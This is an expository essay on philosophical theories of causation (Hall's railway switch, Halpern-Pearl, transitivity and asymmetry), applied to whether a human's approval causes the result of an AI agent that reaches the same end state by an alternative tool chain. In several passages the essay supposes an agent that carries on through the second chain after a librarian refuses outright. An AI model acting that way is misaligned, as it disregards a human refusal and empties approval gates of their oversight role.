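# Human approval as a switch between AI execution paths with the same outcome

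## An approval that changes the route but not the result

An approval switch is a human decision that determines which of two courses an AI agent takes to the same result. The agent asks for permission, then takes one course if the human approves and the other if the human refuses. Since the result comes about either way, one can doubt whether the approval is among its causes. Philosophers of causation call this structure a switch, after a story Ned Hall published in 2000 about a railway engineer who sends a train down one of two tracks that later rejoin. They disagree about whether the engineer causes the train to arrive, and the same disagreement applies to the approval.

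The agents discussed here are language models that can act on things outside the conversation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates the model from the "harness" around it, the software that supplies the model's tools, handles its credentials and contains any gates where a person has to approve a step. The model proposes an action, the harness mediates it, and something in the outside world changes. A single action is a tool call, such as a database query or a file edit. A tool chain is the sequence of tool calls the agent uses to reach a result.

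### The shared record

Suppose an agent maintains a town library's shared record of opening hours. It asks the librarian whether it may change Saturday's closing time from four o'clock to five. The agent makes the change through one tool chain if she approves and through another if she refuses. Either way, the record ends up showing five o'clock. This is the end state, meaning the result whose cause is in question, described without the route to it. Researchers often test agents by inspecting the state in which they leave their environment, and such a test would pass both chains.

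In this case, the librarian approves, the first chain runs, and the second never starts. Did her approval cause the record to show five o'clock?

If the librarian had refused, she could have meant two things. She may have meant "not this way". In that case she is content for the hours to change but objects to the first chain, perhaps because a colleague is relying on it that morning, and the second chain is the fallback that the library intended for this situation. Or she may have meant "not at all". In that case she does not want the record to show five o'clock, perhaps because the staff are still discussing the new hours, and an agent that carries on through the second chain has failed to honour her refusal. Zhu and Cai use the term "delegated authority" for the changes of state that a system may initiate and the authorization that each of them needs. In those terms, she withholds authority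 only for the first chain if she means "not this way", and for the change itself if she means "not at all".

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

The two readings differ on whether the agent would have respected a refusal from the librarian. Because she approved, someone who watched the update go through could not tell from that alone which reading is correct.

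### Hall's engineer

The railway story comes from Hall's *Causation and the Price of Transitivity* (2000). An engineer stands by a switch in the tracks as a train approaches. She flips the switch, and the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The two tracks rejoin further on, so the train still reaches its destination. Hall also stipulates that it arrives at the same time and in the same manner as it would have if she had left the switch alone.

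Each element has a counterpart in the library, and each pair shares a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| On the railway | In the library | Variable |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer flips the switch | The librarian approves | A |
| The train takes the right-hand track | The first tool chain completes | R1 |
| The train takes the left-hand track | The second tool chain completes | R2 |
| The train arrives | The record shows five o'clock | S |

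If the left-hand track were longer, the flip would bring the train in sooner, and one could simply call it a cause of the early arrival. The stipulation about time and manner rules out this answer. *Causes and Explanations*, by the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008; journal version 2005), uses an example from Jonathan Bennett that shows why such details matter. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and in June lightning sets it alight. Had it not rained, the forest would have burned in May and there would have been no June fire. Bennett nevertheless thought it unacceptable to conclude that the rain caused the forest fire, and Halpern and Pearl agree. On their account, the rain caused the forest to burn in June as opposed to May, but it did not cause the forest to burn.

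A real agent would seldom meet the stipulation exactly. The two chains would probably finish some seconds apart and leave different log entries, and the approval plainly has something to do with those differences. The dispute about the approval switch concerns only the closing time in the record.

The railway example also captures less than the library example, because the engineer can only choose a track, not stop the train. Leaving the switch alone corresponds exactly to a refusal that means "not this way", but nothing corresponds to a refusal that means "not at all", since nobody in Hall's story wants the train to stay away.

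### Causal models and the but-for test

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes type causality, which concerns general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causality, which concerns particular events that happened, such as one man's thirty years of smoking and the cancer he got last year. Whether this approval caused this record to show five o'clock is a question of actual causality, while whether approvals tend to lead to updated records is a question of type causality.

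The best-known test for an actual cause is the but-for test, which lawyers also use. Under this test, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Halpern and Pearl trace the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". David Lewis gave the idea a formal basis in 1973.

A causal model gives a disciplined way to work out what would have happened, which the test requires. The model is a set of variables together with equations that determine the values of some variables from the values of others. The remaining variables get their values from outside the model and make up the background. In the library example, the background includes whatever moved the librarian to approve. It can also include the facts that the network was up and that the agent had access to the record, much as an investigator of a forest fire takes oxygen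 for granted. Halpern and Pearl allow only variables whose values are set inside the model to be causes, so an investigator who leaves oxygen in the background will not find it among the causes of the fire, though for a fire on Mount Everest it might well belong there.

Three equations describe the library:

R1 = A

R2 = not-A

S = R1 or R2

The first chain completes if the librarian approves, the second completes if she does not, and the record shows five o'clock if either completes. When these rules are written as equations, the equals sign works like assignment in a programming language. The right-hand side sets the left-hand side, so the approval determines whether the first chain runs, and not the reverse.

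This one-way character matters for interventions. Intervening on a variable means setting its value by hand, discarding its own equation and letting the other equations run. Suppose the librarian has approved and we set R1 to 0 to represent the first chain breaking down halfway. A stays at 1 because no equation leads from the chain back to the librarian. R2 stays at 0 because the second chain starts only on a refusal. S is then 0, so the record keeps its old closing time. Completing the first chain therefore passes the but-for test for the end state.

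The approval itself does not. In the actual case A is 1, and substitution gives:

R1 = 1, R2 = not-1 = 0, S = 1 or 0 = 1.

Now set A to 0 by hand:

R1 = 0, R2 = not-0 = 1, S = 0 or 1 = 1.

The record shows five o'clock in both cases. Substituting the first two equations into the third also shows this, since it gives S = A or not-A, which is 1 whatever the value of A. The approval changes R1 and R2 but not S. If the librarian had refused and the second chain had updated the record, her refusal would not have been a but-for cause of the update either.

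All of this depends on the second equation. If an agent treats a refusal as "not at all" and stops, R2 is 0 whatever the librarian answers, and S equals A. Her approval then passes the but-for test, because a refusal would have left the record unchanged. Whether an approval is a but-for cause therefore depends on what the agent would have done after a refusal, even when two approvals look identical on the screen and the same tool calls follow. The equations do not represent what the librarian would have meant by refusing. As long as the agent would go on to the second chain, they are the same whether she intended that chain as a fallback or the agent would be disregarding her refusal.

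### Suzy, Billy and the limits of the test

By the but-for test, the answer is no, but almost nobody who works on causation thinks that test is a complete account of it. Halpern takes the standard counterexample from L. A. Paul and Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle instead. The shattering therefore does not depend on Suzy's throw, yet by common sense, her throw caused it.

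A model with three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters) cannot show whose rock broke the bottle, since the bottle shatters if either of them throws and the two throws play the same part. Halpern and Pearl add two variables for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. When both throw, only Suzy's rock hits. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit and the bottle would still have shattered, so the but-for test still fails, but the larger model shows whose rock broke the bottle.

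Halpern and Pearl conclude that, in general, arguing that one candidate and not the other was the cause requires a variable whose value depends on which of them it was. If two people fired at a man from different sides and one bullet killed him, a court will want to know which side it entered from. In the library example, R1 and R2 are variables of that kind, and their values could be read from the agent's log of tool calls. The approval switch is unusual because everyone can know exactly which chain ran, and what would have happened otherwise, and still disagree about whether the approval caused the result.

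In *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, Stephen Yablo calls events like Billy's throw "understudies" because they would have caused the effect if the real cause had been absent. The general problem is called preemption. In early preemption, the cause stops the backup before it can bring about the effect by its own route. An approval that keeps the second tool chain from starting looks at first sight like an example of this.

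On Halpern and Pearl's account, an event can be a cause even if it doesn't change the timing of the effect or anything else about it. Suzy's rock broke the bottle a moment sooner than Billy's would have, but they extend the story to an effect that her throw didn't alter. On Tuesday night Joe is unable to drink his favourite chocolate cocktail from the bottle, and he would have been unable to drink it at precisely the same time and in the same manner if Billy's rock had broken the bottle. They still count Suzy's throw as a cause of Joe's going without. The stipulation about time and manner therefore doesn't put the approval in a weaker position than Suzy's throw.

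Suzy's and Billy's throws both fail the but-for test, because either throw alone would have shattered the bottle, but only Suzy's is a cause. Failing the test therefore doesn't settle whether the approval contributed to the end state, and both those who say it did and those who say it didn't need other reasons.

### Two causes at once

One tempting reason comes from symmetric overdetermination, which resembles a switch on paper. Two causes both operate, and each is sufficient for the effect. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a tree in a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match, either of which is enough to burn the forest down. (Suzy's and Billy's rocks would be another example if they had hit the bottle at the same instant.) The forest burns if there is lightning or a match, which has the same form as S = R1 or R2. Neither is a but-for cause, because the forest would still burn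 if only one were removed. In a damper forest, where the fire needs both, each is a but-for cause.

Accounts of causation differ over how to describe the causes of the dry forest fire. Halpern and Pearl's version has two arsonists who each drop a match, and they count each match as a cause. Under Halpern's later definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. Both accounts treat each event as contributing to the fire.

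Overdetermination could also occur in a library. Suppose the agent needs one librarian's approval, the record stays as it is without it, and two librarians approve. Neither approval is a but-for cause of the update. But if both librarians had refused, the record would still show four o'clock, so the two approvals together make a difference that neither makes alone.

The approval switch offers no such pair. There is one decision, and the end state is the same whichever way it goes. Lightning and a match can occur together because they are independent, but A determines both R1 and R2 and always gives them opposite values. When the librarian approves, the second chain writes nothing to the record, so it is unlike the match, which set part of the forest on fire.

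## The case for calling the approval a cause

Those who count the approval as a cause rely on transitivity, the principle that if C causes D and D causes E, then C causes E. Applied to the library, it gives a short argument:

1. The approval caused the first tool chain to run.
2. The first tool chain caused the record to show five o'clock.
3. Therefore the approval caused the record to show five o'clock.

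Both premises hold in the model. The first chain depends on the approval, since R1 = A, and the end state depends on the first chain, as the intervention on R1 showed. Each premise therefore describes a but-for cause. Halpern points out in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* that all the counterfactual accounts accept these as causes, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject transitivity.

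The second premise is more open to objection. One might object that if the first chain had not run, it would have been because the librarian had refused, and the second chain would then have updated the record. David Lewis used the term "backtracking" for this kind of reasoning from a later event to what must have happened earlier, and he excluded it. On his view, we should suppose that the approval was given but somehow failed to start the chain. Broadbent (2010), in *Causes of causes*, replies that the objection does not need backtracking. In his version of the bottle story, Able throws a rock, and Baker would have thrown one if Able had not. Suppose that Able throws and misses. Baker might then throw, and the bottle might still smash.

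The same thing could happen in the library. Some agents would try the second chain if the first broke down halfway. The equation for the second chain would then be R2 = not-R1, and S would equal R1 or not-R1, which is always 1, so the end state would no longer depend on the first chain. The argument therefore covers only agents that turn to the second chain after a refusal but not after a breakdown. For agents that also turn to it after a breakdown, a defender has to show on other grounds that the first chain is a cause, as with Suzy's throw.

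### Why causation might have to be transitive

Halpern quotes Hall's 2000 paper, which says that the transitivity of causation "seems to many a bedrock datum", one of the few things we can know about causation without investigation.

The best support for this confidence comes from how people explain things. Unwin (2010), in *Transitivity and the Ontology of Causation*, points out that almost any cause produces its effect through intermediate mechanisms, and that discovering them is discovering how the cause brought about the effect. Suppose an investigator reconstructs the library update from the log. The librarian clicks "approve", the agent's software receives the answer, the first tool call opens the record, and a later call writes the new closing time. Each step causes the next. If someone then asked for proof that the click caused the new closing time, it is hard to see what more the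 investigator could add. If causation were not transitive, explanations of this kind would always have a gap.

Unwin nevertheless ends up doubting the principle, because separate causal chains often share an event. If two pairs of people are talking in one room, both conversations pass through the same vibrating air, and transitivity would seem to make a remark in one conversation a cause of a reply in the other. One could answer that the vibrations are not a single event, but Unwin thinks separating them is harder than it looks.

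Lewis gave another reason in his 1973 paper "Causation", where he wanted to keep the idea that causation rests on dependence while allowing for causes that have backups. He therefore defined a cause as the start of a chain in which each event depends on the one before, so the effect need not depend directly on the first event. *Causality and the Transitivity of Counterfactuals* quotes his conclusion that "causation must always be transitive", whereas dependence may not be. On this definition, the approval is a cause if both premises are granted.

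Lewis later revised much of this theory but kept the chain of dependence. In *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2000), he widens dependence to cover when and how an effect occurs as well as whether it does. Given Hall's stipulation about time and manner, the wider relation does not connect the approval directly to the end state. But Lewis still holds that following dependence step by step gives the right answer in cases of early preemption, and such a chain can connect the approval to the end state.

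Broadbent thinks preemption is a poor reason to accept transitivity. Accepting it for that reason sacrifices one set of intuitions about causes to save a theory about another, and accounts such as Halpern and Pearl's can count Suzy's throw as a cause without transitivity. He finds it more persuasive that causal relations ordinarily combine into longer ones. For example, when a player strikes the white ball, which hits the red, which drops into the pocket, the player has pocketed the red. This is close to Unwin's point about mechanisms, and it seems to be the strongest reason offered for transitivity.

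### The unreliable system

Lewis also discussed a switch in *Postscripts to "Causation"* (Lewis, 1986). Two systems can produce the same effect, but one is much more reliable than the other. Lewis imagines that the reliable system is already running, and he throws a switch that turns it off and turns the unreliable one on. By luck, the unreliable system works. Lewis concludes that he caused the effect, even though his act made it less likely and it would probably have happened anyway.

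Lewis's reasoning depends on an event partway through the unreliable system's operation, after the reliable system has stopped. Throwing the switch made this event much more likely. By the time the event occurred, nothing else was going to bring about the effect, so the event made the effect much more likely. The act therefore caused a cause of the effect, and on Lewis's view that makes it a cause of the effect too. He requires a cause to raise the probability of the next event in the chain, but it need not raise the probability of the final effect.

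In the library example, suppose that the second tool chain works 95 per cent of the time and the first only 60 per cent. The approval then lowers the chance of an updated record from 95 per cent to 60. But the first chain would not have opened the record for editing without the approval, and once the agent has committed to that chain, the record will probably stay unchanged unless the chain opens it. If the update then succeeds, by Lewis's reasoning, the approval is a cause of it.

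The story shows that the approval still counts as a cause when it makes the result less likely, which the engineer's story leaves open. But it doesn't independently support transitivity, because its last step, from "caused a cause" to "caused", relies on transitivity. A reader who doubts that step in the library example will doubt it here too.

### Production and dependence

Those who call the approval a cause also have to explain why failing the but-for test should not count against it. Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) that the word "cause" covers two relations between events. One is dependence, which is exactly what the but-for test checks. The other is production, in which one event helps bring about another.

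Hall offers only a speculative analysis of production, but he assigns it three properties. It is transitive. It is local, meaning that a continuous series of events connects the cause to the effect through space and time. It is also intrinsic, meaning that a process is causal because of its own character and the laws of nature. Dependence lacks these properties, but unlike production, it can hold between things that fail to happen. If a colleague could have stopped the update and did not, the new closing time depends on her inaction, but her inaction did not produce it.

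The new closing time does not depend on the approval, but it is less clear whether the approval produces it. The engineer does not push the train, which was already moving when she flipped the switch, so one could say that she only directs it. Similarly, before the agent asked, it was already going to change the closing time whatever the librarian said, and her answer only determined how.

This objection holds only if a producer has to supply the impetus, and on Hall's account it does not. He uses "cause" in what he calls an egalitarian sense, which counts the oxygen and the dry wood among the causes of a forest fire along with the lightning. The wood does not start the fire, but it helps generate it. The approval can likewise help generate the update if an unbroken series of events leads from the approval to the record, and the log appears to contain such a series.

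How the approval gate works may matter more than where the impetus comes from. The gate could have either of two designs, and the librarian would see the same button in both. In one, the agent's software waits for a "yes" and starts the first chain when it arrives, so it is natural to say that the approval produces the chain. In the other, the chain is ready to run but a hold keeps it back, and the approval removes the hold. This is double prevention, in which one event prevents something that would have prevented another. Hall argues that double prevention involves dependence rather than production. In the second design, then, the approval causes the first chain to run only in the sense of dependence, while the first chain causes the end state in the sense of production as well. "Cause" would then have two senses in the three-line argument, and the transitivity of production would not make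 it valid.

A defender who accepts that production is intrinsic can also argue without transitivity. A second library could have the same agent, the same approval and the same first chain, but no second chain. The approval would then clearly be a but-for cause of the new closing time. The same sequence of events leads from the click to the record in both libraries. If whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself, the approval must be a cause in the first library too, because the unused second chain is not part of that process.

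Lewis once used this kind of reasoning for Suzy's throw, comparing it with a throw in a world without Billy. He gives it up in *Causation as Influence* because of a case in which a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the higher rank when orders conflict, and Lewis takes it that they advance because of the major's order. But the process that starts with the sergeant's shout may be just like one that would have made the soldiers advance if the major had been silent. By that comparison, the sergeant's order would then be a cause, which Lewis thinks is wrong. So the argument from the second library depends on the thesis that production is intrinsic, and Lewis and Hall disagree about that thesis.

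### The refusal would be a cause too

The transitivity argument would work equally well if the librarian had refused. Her refusal would have caused the second chain to run, and that chain would have caused the record to show five o'clock, so her refusal would have caused the record to show five o'clock.

If she meant "not this way", this is odd but tolerable, since the library intended the second chain for such occasions. But if she meant "not at all", her refusal would have caused the change she was forbidding.

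Defenders can accept this and explain why it sounds wrong. Hall warns against testing a theory of causation with judgments about which causes deserve mention. If someone asks what caused today's snowfall, nobody cites the Big Bang, but it may still be among the causes. He replies similarly about the April rain that delayed a forest fire until June. The forest's presence in June is one of the causes of the June fire, and the rain is part of the reason the forest was still there. Someone who denies that the rain was a cause of the fire needs a better reason than that the claim sounds implausible. By the same reasoning, the refusal would be among the causes of the new closing time, but this would not imply anything about who was to blame for it.

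This reply refutes the charge of contradiction. The librarian gives only one answer, so approval and refusal are never both causes of the same update. But the reply is less convincing about the oddity. Oxygen and the Big Bang don't seem like causes because they are too ordinary or too remote to mention. A refusal that the agent disregards is neither, and an investigator would probably report it first. Broadbent makes the related point that, for transitivity in general, being generous about what counts as a cause helps with events very distant from an effect, but not with short chains in which the first event seems to work against the last.

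The defender also cannot use Hall's solution to the rain example. Hall concludes that the rain is not a cause of the fire in the sense of production, because it only kept the forest from burning earlier. But a refusal that starts the second chain sets off a connected series of tool calls that ends in the record, so if the approval produces the end state, the refusal would too. A defender has to accept both verdicts, and then "the librarian's answer caused the new closing time" gives no information about whether a different answer would have kept the old one.

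### Two doctors

Other cases besides switches also raise problems for transitivity. Halpern takes one from an early version of Hall's 2004 paper. Billy is in hospital with a serious but nonfatal disease. Monday's doctor gives him a dose of medicine. Tuesday's doctor would have treated him if Monday's had not, but sees that he has had his dose and does not give him another. One dose is harmless, but two are lethal.

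Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor not to treat Billy. The absence of a second dose caused Billy to be alive on Wednesday, since both doses together would have killed him. By transitivity, Monday's treatment caused him to be alive on Wednesday. But if Monday's doctor had done nothing, Tuesday's doctor would have treated Billy, and he would have been alive anyway. Monday's treatment made a second dose dangerous and also prevented it. Halpern says the treatment counts as a cause of Billy's being alive on Lewis's definition, but not on the definitions he surveys that do not build in transitivity.

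On Hall's division, Billy's case differs from the engineer's. The middle step in Billy's chain is the absence of a second dose. An absence can stand in relations of dependence but cannot produce anything, so the transitivity of production does not apply to that chain. The train's journey along the right-hand track is an event, and so is the first tool chain. Someone who follows Hall can therefore apply transitivity to the cases of the engineer and the approval without concluding that the first dose produced Billy's survival by preventing the second.

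Keeping transitivity this way means giving up any deep connection between dependence and the central kind of causation. This is the "price" in the 2000 paper's title, and in a passage that Unwin quotes, Hall calls it "a price well worth paying". The but-for test then no longer settles whether something is a cause in the central sense. An event can fail the test and still be such a cause, as the approval is supposed to, and an event or omission can pass it without being one, like the colleague's failure to stop the update. People who came to causation through the but-for test, including lawyers, may find this hard to accept.

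### When transitivity holds

Halpern takes a different course. He accepts that causation is not transitive in general and asks when an inference along a chain is safe. His conditions concern three variables, X1, X2 and X3, where X1 is a but-for cause of X2 and X2 of X3. He proves that X1 is then a but-for cause of X3 if two further conditions hold:

- (a) for every value that X2 can take, some value of X1 would give it that value;
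- (b) X2 lies on every causal path from X1 to X3.

Billy's case fails condition (b). Monday's treatment affects his health through what Tuesday's doctor does, but also directly, because a first dose makes a second one lethal. These two influences cancel out. The approval fails the same condition in the model with R1 and R2. If X1 is A, X2 is R1 and X3 is S, a path runs from A to S through R2 instead of R1. Condition (a) holds, since approval makes R1 equal to 1 and refusal makes it 0.

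One can also describe the library with a single variable for the route, which is 0 if neither chain runs, 1 if the first does and 2 if the second does. Every path from the approval to the record then passes through the route, so (b) holds. But (a) fails, because no answer the librarian can give would set the route to 0. Halpern illustrates this failure with an example from Michael McDermott. A dog bites Jim's right hand, so he uses his left to press the button that detonates a bomb. The bite caused him to press with his left hand, and the pressing caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion. The bite affects which hand Jim uses, but he presses the button whether or not the dog bites him.

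| Case | Middle variable | (a) Every value within reach | (b) On every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library, separate chains | R1 | Yes | No |
| Library, one variable for the route | Route | No | Yes |
| Agent that stops after a refusal | R1 | Yes | Yes |
| Two doctors | Tuesday's treatment | Yes | No |
| Dog bite | Which hand presses, if any | No | Yes |

For the agent that stops after a refusal, the only path runs through R1, so both conditions hold and the three-line argument is sound.

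Conditions (a) and (b) are sufficient for transitivity but not necessary. Halpern also gives a necessary and sufficient condition, which is that X3 differs from its actual value when X1 is set to some alternative value and X2 to the value that follows from it. The only alternative for the approval is A = 0, which gives R1 = 0. With both set to 0, R2 is 1 and S is still 1, so the inference that the approval is a but-for cause fails.

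Defenders can fairly answer that they never claimed the approval was a but-for cause. Halpern's results do not refute someone who thinks that production is transitive, but they do weaken the argument from explanation, in which defenders asked what an investigator could still need after establishing every link. Under condition (b), the investigator still needs to know whether the approval also leads to the end state by a path that avoids the first chain. The log of tool calls would not show such a path, because the second chain never ran.

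Halpern also suggests why transitivity seems so obvious. In ordinary cases, like the billiard shot, a ball stays still unless something strikes it, and when events have defaults of this kind, it is safe to infer that the first event in a chain caused the last. He bases this suggestion on introspection and an informal poll of colleagues, so it is a conjecture about how people think. But if it is right, the intuition that Hall reported as fundamental comes from cases unlike the approval switch. Hall also later changed his mind about switches.

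## The case for saying the approval is not a cause

Seven years after he told the story of the engineer, Hall wrote in *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007) that his earlier effort to think of switches like hers as causes was probably a mistake. He said that many people, himself included, judge that switches are not causes. In 2026, the philosopher Sander Beckers still called this the majority view.

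In his earlier effort, Hall tried to explain away the majority's judgment. Björnsson discusses a variant of the railway story that Hall used for this purpose in *How effects depend on their causes, why causal transitivity fails*. In this variant, the flip sends the train along an ordinary track. If the engineer had left the switch alone, the train would have stopped, and people would have taken it apart, shipped the pieces and put them back together in time for it to arrive exactly as it did. Most of us are far less inclined to deny that the flip caused the arrival here than in the plain story. Hall suggested that in the plain story the two journeys are so alike that we treat them as one event, which the flip alters but does not cause.

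Björnsson reverses the variant, so that the flip sends the train off to be dismantled, and without the flip it would have rolled straight to the station. The two journeys are as different as before, but he believes most people go back to denying that the flip caused the arrival, so the judgment cannot depend on how similar the journeys are. His own explanation is that people easily overlook a bizarre journey that never took place, so the arrival seems to them to depend on the flip.

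The same could happen in the library. If the second tool chain took an elaborate route through an archived copy of the record, people reading the log might think the approval caused the new closing time only because they had not thought of that route.

Björnsson relies on the literature and on conversations with non-philosophers, not on a survey. He also aims to describe the criteria people use when they judge causes. Someone who thinks of causation as a physical process could accept everything he reports and still call the approval a cause. To show that the approval is not a cause, the majority needs a principle as well as a shared reaction.

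### A cause and its absence

In *Causes as Difference-Makers* (2005), Carolina Sartorio proposed that an event is a cause of an effect only if the event's absence would not also have been a cause of that effect. Beckers and Vennekens adopt this principle in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation* and call it asymmetry. The name can mislead, because a relation is usually called asymmetric if it never holds in both directions, while this principle compares an event with its own absence. The principle is based on the idea that causes make a difference, so whether an event happens should matter to its causal role.

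Asymmetry is a weaker requirement than the but-for test. Suppose again that one approval is enough and two librarians approve. If the first had refused, the second's approval would have led to the update, and the first's refusal would have played no part in it. The first approval can therefore be a cause under asymmetry, although it fails the but-for test.

The approval switch is different:

1. If dependence is enough for causation and causation is transitive, the librarian's approval causes the record to show five o'clock.
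2. By the same reasoning, if she had refused, her refusal would have caused the record to show five o'clock.
3. By asymmetry, her approval is a cause only if her refusal would not have been one.
4. Line 2 makes her refusal a cause, so her approval is not one, which contradicts line 1.

Beckers and Vennekens use the railway version of this argument to prove that three principles cannot all be true: dependence is enough for causation, causation is transitive, and causation is asymmetric. They reject transitivity, while those who call the approval a cause reject asymmetry.

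Giving up transitivity only removes the reason for calling the approval a cause. Asymmetry alone would still allow one of the two answers to be a cause if the other was not. But exchanging approval with refusal and the first chain with the second leaves the three equations unchanged. An account that uses only the equations must therefore treat both answers alike, and since asymmetry rules out calling both causes, it can call neither one a cause. Favouring one answer requires something else, such as a view about which answer is normal.

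The majority therefore never have to say that a refusal meaning "not at all" caused the very change that the librarian was forbidding.

### Why transitivity seems right

The majority still has to explain why transitivity seems so obvious. Beckers and Vennekens explain it with a relation weaker than causation, which they call contributing. An event contributes directly to a result if it belongs to a set of actual events that is enough to guarantee the result, but would not be enough without that event. It contributes indirectly if a chain of direct contributions connects it to the result, so contributing is always transitive.

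In the library, approval is enough to make the first chain run, and the first chain is enough to make the record show five o'clock. The approval therefore contributes to the end state, but a refusal would have contributed too, through the second chain. On Beckers and Vennekens's simplest definition, an event causes a result if it contributes to the result and its absence would not have contributed to the same result. A but-for cause must meet the stricter condition that its absence would have contributed to the opposite result.

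| Case | Approval contributes to the update | Refusal would contribute to the update | Approval is a cause | Approval is a but-for cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval switch | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent that stops after a refusal | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two librarians approve, one is enough | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Dependence, causation and contributing are all transitive in the great majority of cases. Someone who traces an update step by step through the log is tracing contributions, and can nearly always safely conclude that the first step caused the last. The inference fails when the absence of the first step would also have contributed to the same result. In effect, Beckers and Vennekens keep transitivity wherever it does not conflict with asymmetry.

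Their rule covers more cases than Halpern's conditions for safe inference, which apply only to chains of but-for causes. They modify McDermott's story of the dog bite so that an accomplice presses a second detonator at the same moment as the bitten man presses his. The explosion no longer depends on the bitten man's pressing his button, so the story no longer contains a chain of but-for causes, but it would be just as odd to say that the bite caused the explosion. Similarly, suppose a colleague happens to write five o'clock into the shared record at the same instant as the first chain does. The first chain is then no longer a but-for cause of the new closing time, but the approval is still not a cause under their definition, because a refusal would still have contributed through the second chain.

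The rule also covers cases that don't look like switches. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but it would be absurd to say the boulder caused him to survive. The rule blocks that inference because, if there had been no boulder, its absence would have contributed to his survival. It blocks the inference about Monday's doctor in the same way, since withholding the first dose would also have helped to keep Billy from a lethal double dose. Hall's notion of production treated the doctors and the engineer differently, whereas this rule explains both cases in the same way.

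Keeping transitivity in other cases also has advantages. Suppose an assassin puts cyanide in a victim's coffee and an accomplice adds a liquid that reacts with the coffee to form arsenic. Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, the liquid is a cause of death, but it isn't if it forms arsenic by reacting with the cyanide instead. Beckers and Vennekens see no reason for the difference, because the victim swallows two lethal poisons in both versions. On their account, the liquid is a cause in both, because leaving it out could not have contributed to the death.

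They do not regard their simple definition as complete. It ignores timing, so it cannot single out Suzy's throw as the cause of the broken bottle. Asymmetry may also exclude causes that work by stopping a backup, since without such a cause the backup would start.

### Sufficient along a network

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, reaches the majority verdict on the engineer from a different starting point, the old idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. In one of his examples, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice stands, and more complicated rules apply if they disagree. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay. The first two votes together guarantee the round-up however the others vote, and neither guarantees it alone, so Beckers counts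 those two votes as causes and the three votes against as irrelevant. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, all five votes are causes if the model contains only the votes and the outcome, and Halpern agrees that this is wrong.

To apply the idea to longer chains, Beckers defines "sufficient" for causal models. He calls a setting directly sufficient for a result if the result follows no matter how we set all the other variables. This is too strict for most causes. Approval is not directly sufficient for the new closing time, because we could approve and then intervene to stop both chains. But if we again use the single variable for the route, with 1 for the first chain and 2 for the second, approval is directly sufficient for the route to be 1, and a route of 1 is directly sufficient for the record to show five o'clock. Beckers then calls approval sufficient for the end state along a network, which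 here consists of the route and the end state.

His definition of a cause has two main conditions:

- The event, perhaps together with other things that actually happened, is sufficient for the effect along some network.
- Some alternative to the event, together with those same other things, is not sufficient for the effect along that network or any part of it.

The approval meets the first condition but fails the second. The only alternative is refusal, which sets the route to 2. A route of 2 is also directly sufficient for five o'clock, so refusal is sufficient along the same network. Beckers argues the same way about the engineer, using one variable for the track, with a third value for when the train breaks down and takes neither track. Without that third value, the train would arrive whatever the variable's value, so the equation for the arrival would not depend on any variable.

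The result changes if we go back to separate variables for the two chains. Approval is directly sufficient for R1 = 1, and R1 = 1 is directly sufficient for S = 1, so approval is sufficient for the end state along the network of R1 and S. Refusal makes R1 equal to 0 and leads to the end state only through R2, which is not in that network. If we set R2 to 0 as well, S is 0, so refusal is not sufficient along the network of R1 and S or any part of it. Both conditions hold, so approval is now a cause under the same definition.

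This result reflects why Beckers looks inside the network. He holds that an event was not necessary if an alternative would have achieved the same end with the same means or fewer. If we give the two chains separate variables, we treat the second as a different means. That may be reasonable if the first chain updates a database and the second works through the library's website, but less so if both make the same database call with slightly different settings. His definition therefore supports the majority only if the two chains amount to two settings of one mechanism.

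Asymmetry does not have this weakness. It depends only on whether a refusal would have contributed to the end state by any path, and a refusal would have done so whether the route is represented by one variable or two. The case against calling the approval a cause is therefore stronger if it rests on asymmetry.

### Two poisons

Dyrkolbotn (2017) rejects the principle in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*. He is criticizing a companion paper in which Beckers and Vennekens also rely on it. In his counterexample, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of one poison and Julie gives him half a lethal dose of another. A third person then chooses one of the two poisons and gives Bob another half dose of it. Bob dies either way, and Dyrkolbotn thinks the third person will typically count as a cause of his death whichever poison they choose. If he is right, an event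 and its alternative can each be a cause of the same effect.

The best reply to the counterexample is that it leaves out an option. The third person could presumably have given Bob nothing, and then he would have lived. When a variable has more than two values, Beckers and Vennekens require only that at least one alternative would not have been a cause. Giving nothing is such an alternative, so the third person can be a cause under their principle. If giving nothing was impossible, the model represents only the choice between the poisons, and it is much less clear that choosing one poison over the other caused the death.

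The librarian may also have a third option, which is not to reply. If the agent does nothing until she answers, the record keeps its old closing time for as long as she stays silent. Her approval is then a cause under the version of asymmetry for several values, and even a but-for cause, because the record would not have changed if she had stayed silent. The record still ends up the same whether she approves or refuses. The majority verdict therefore holds without qualification only if she has to approve or refuse, or if the agent treats silence as a refusal and goes on to the second chain.

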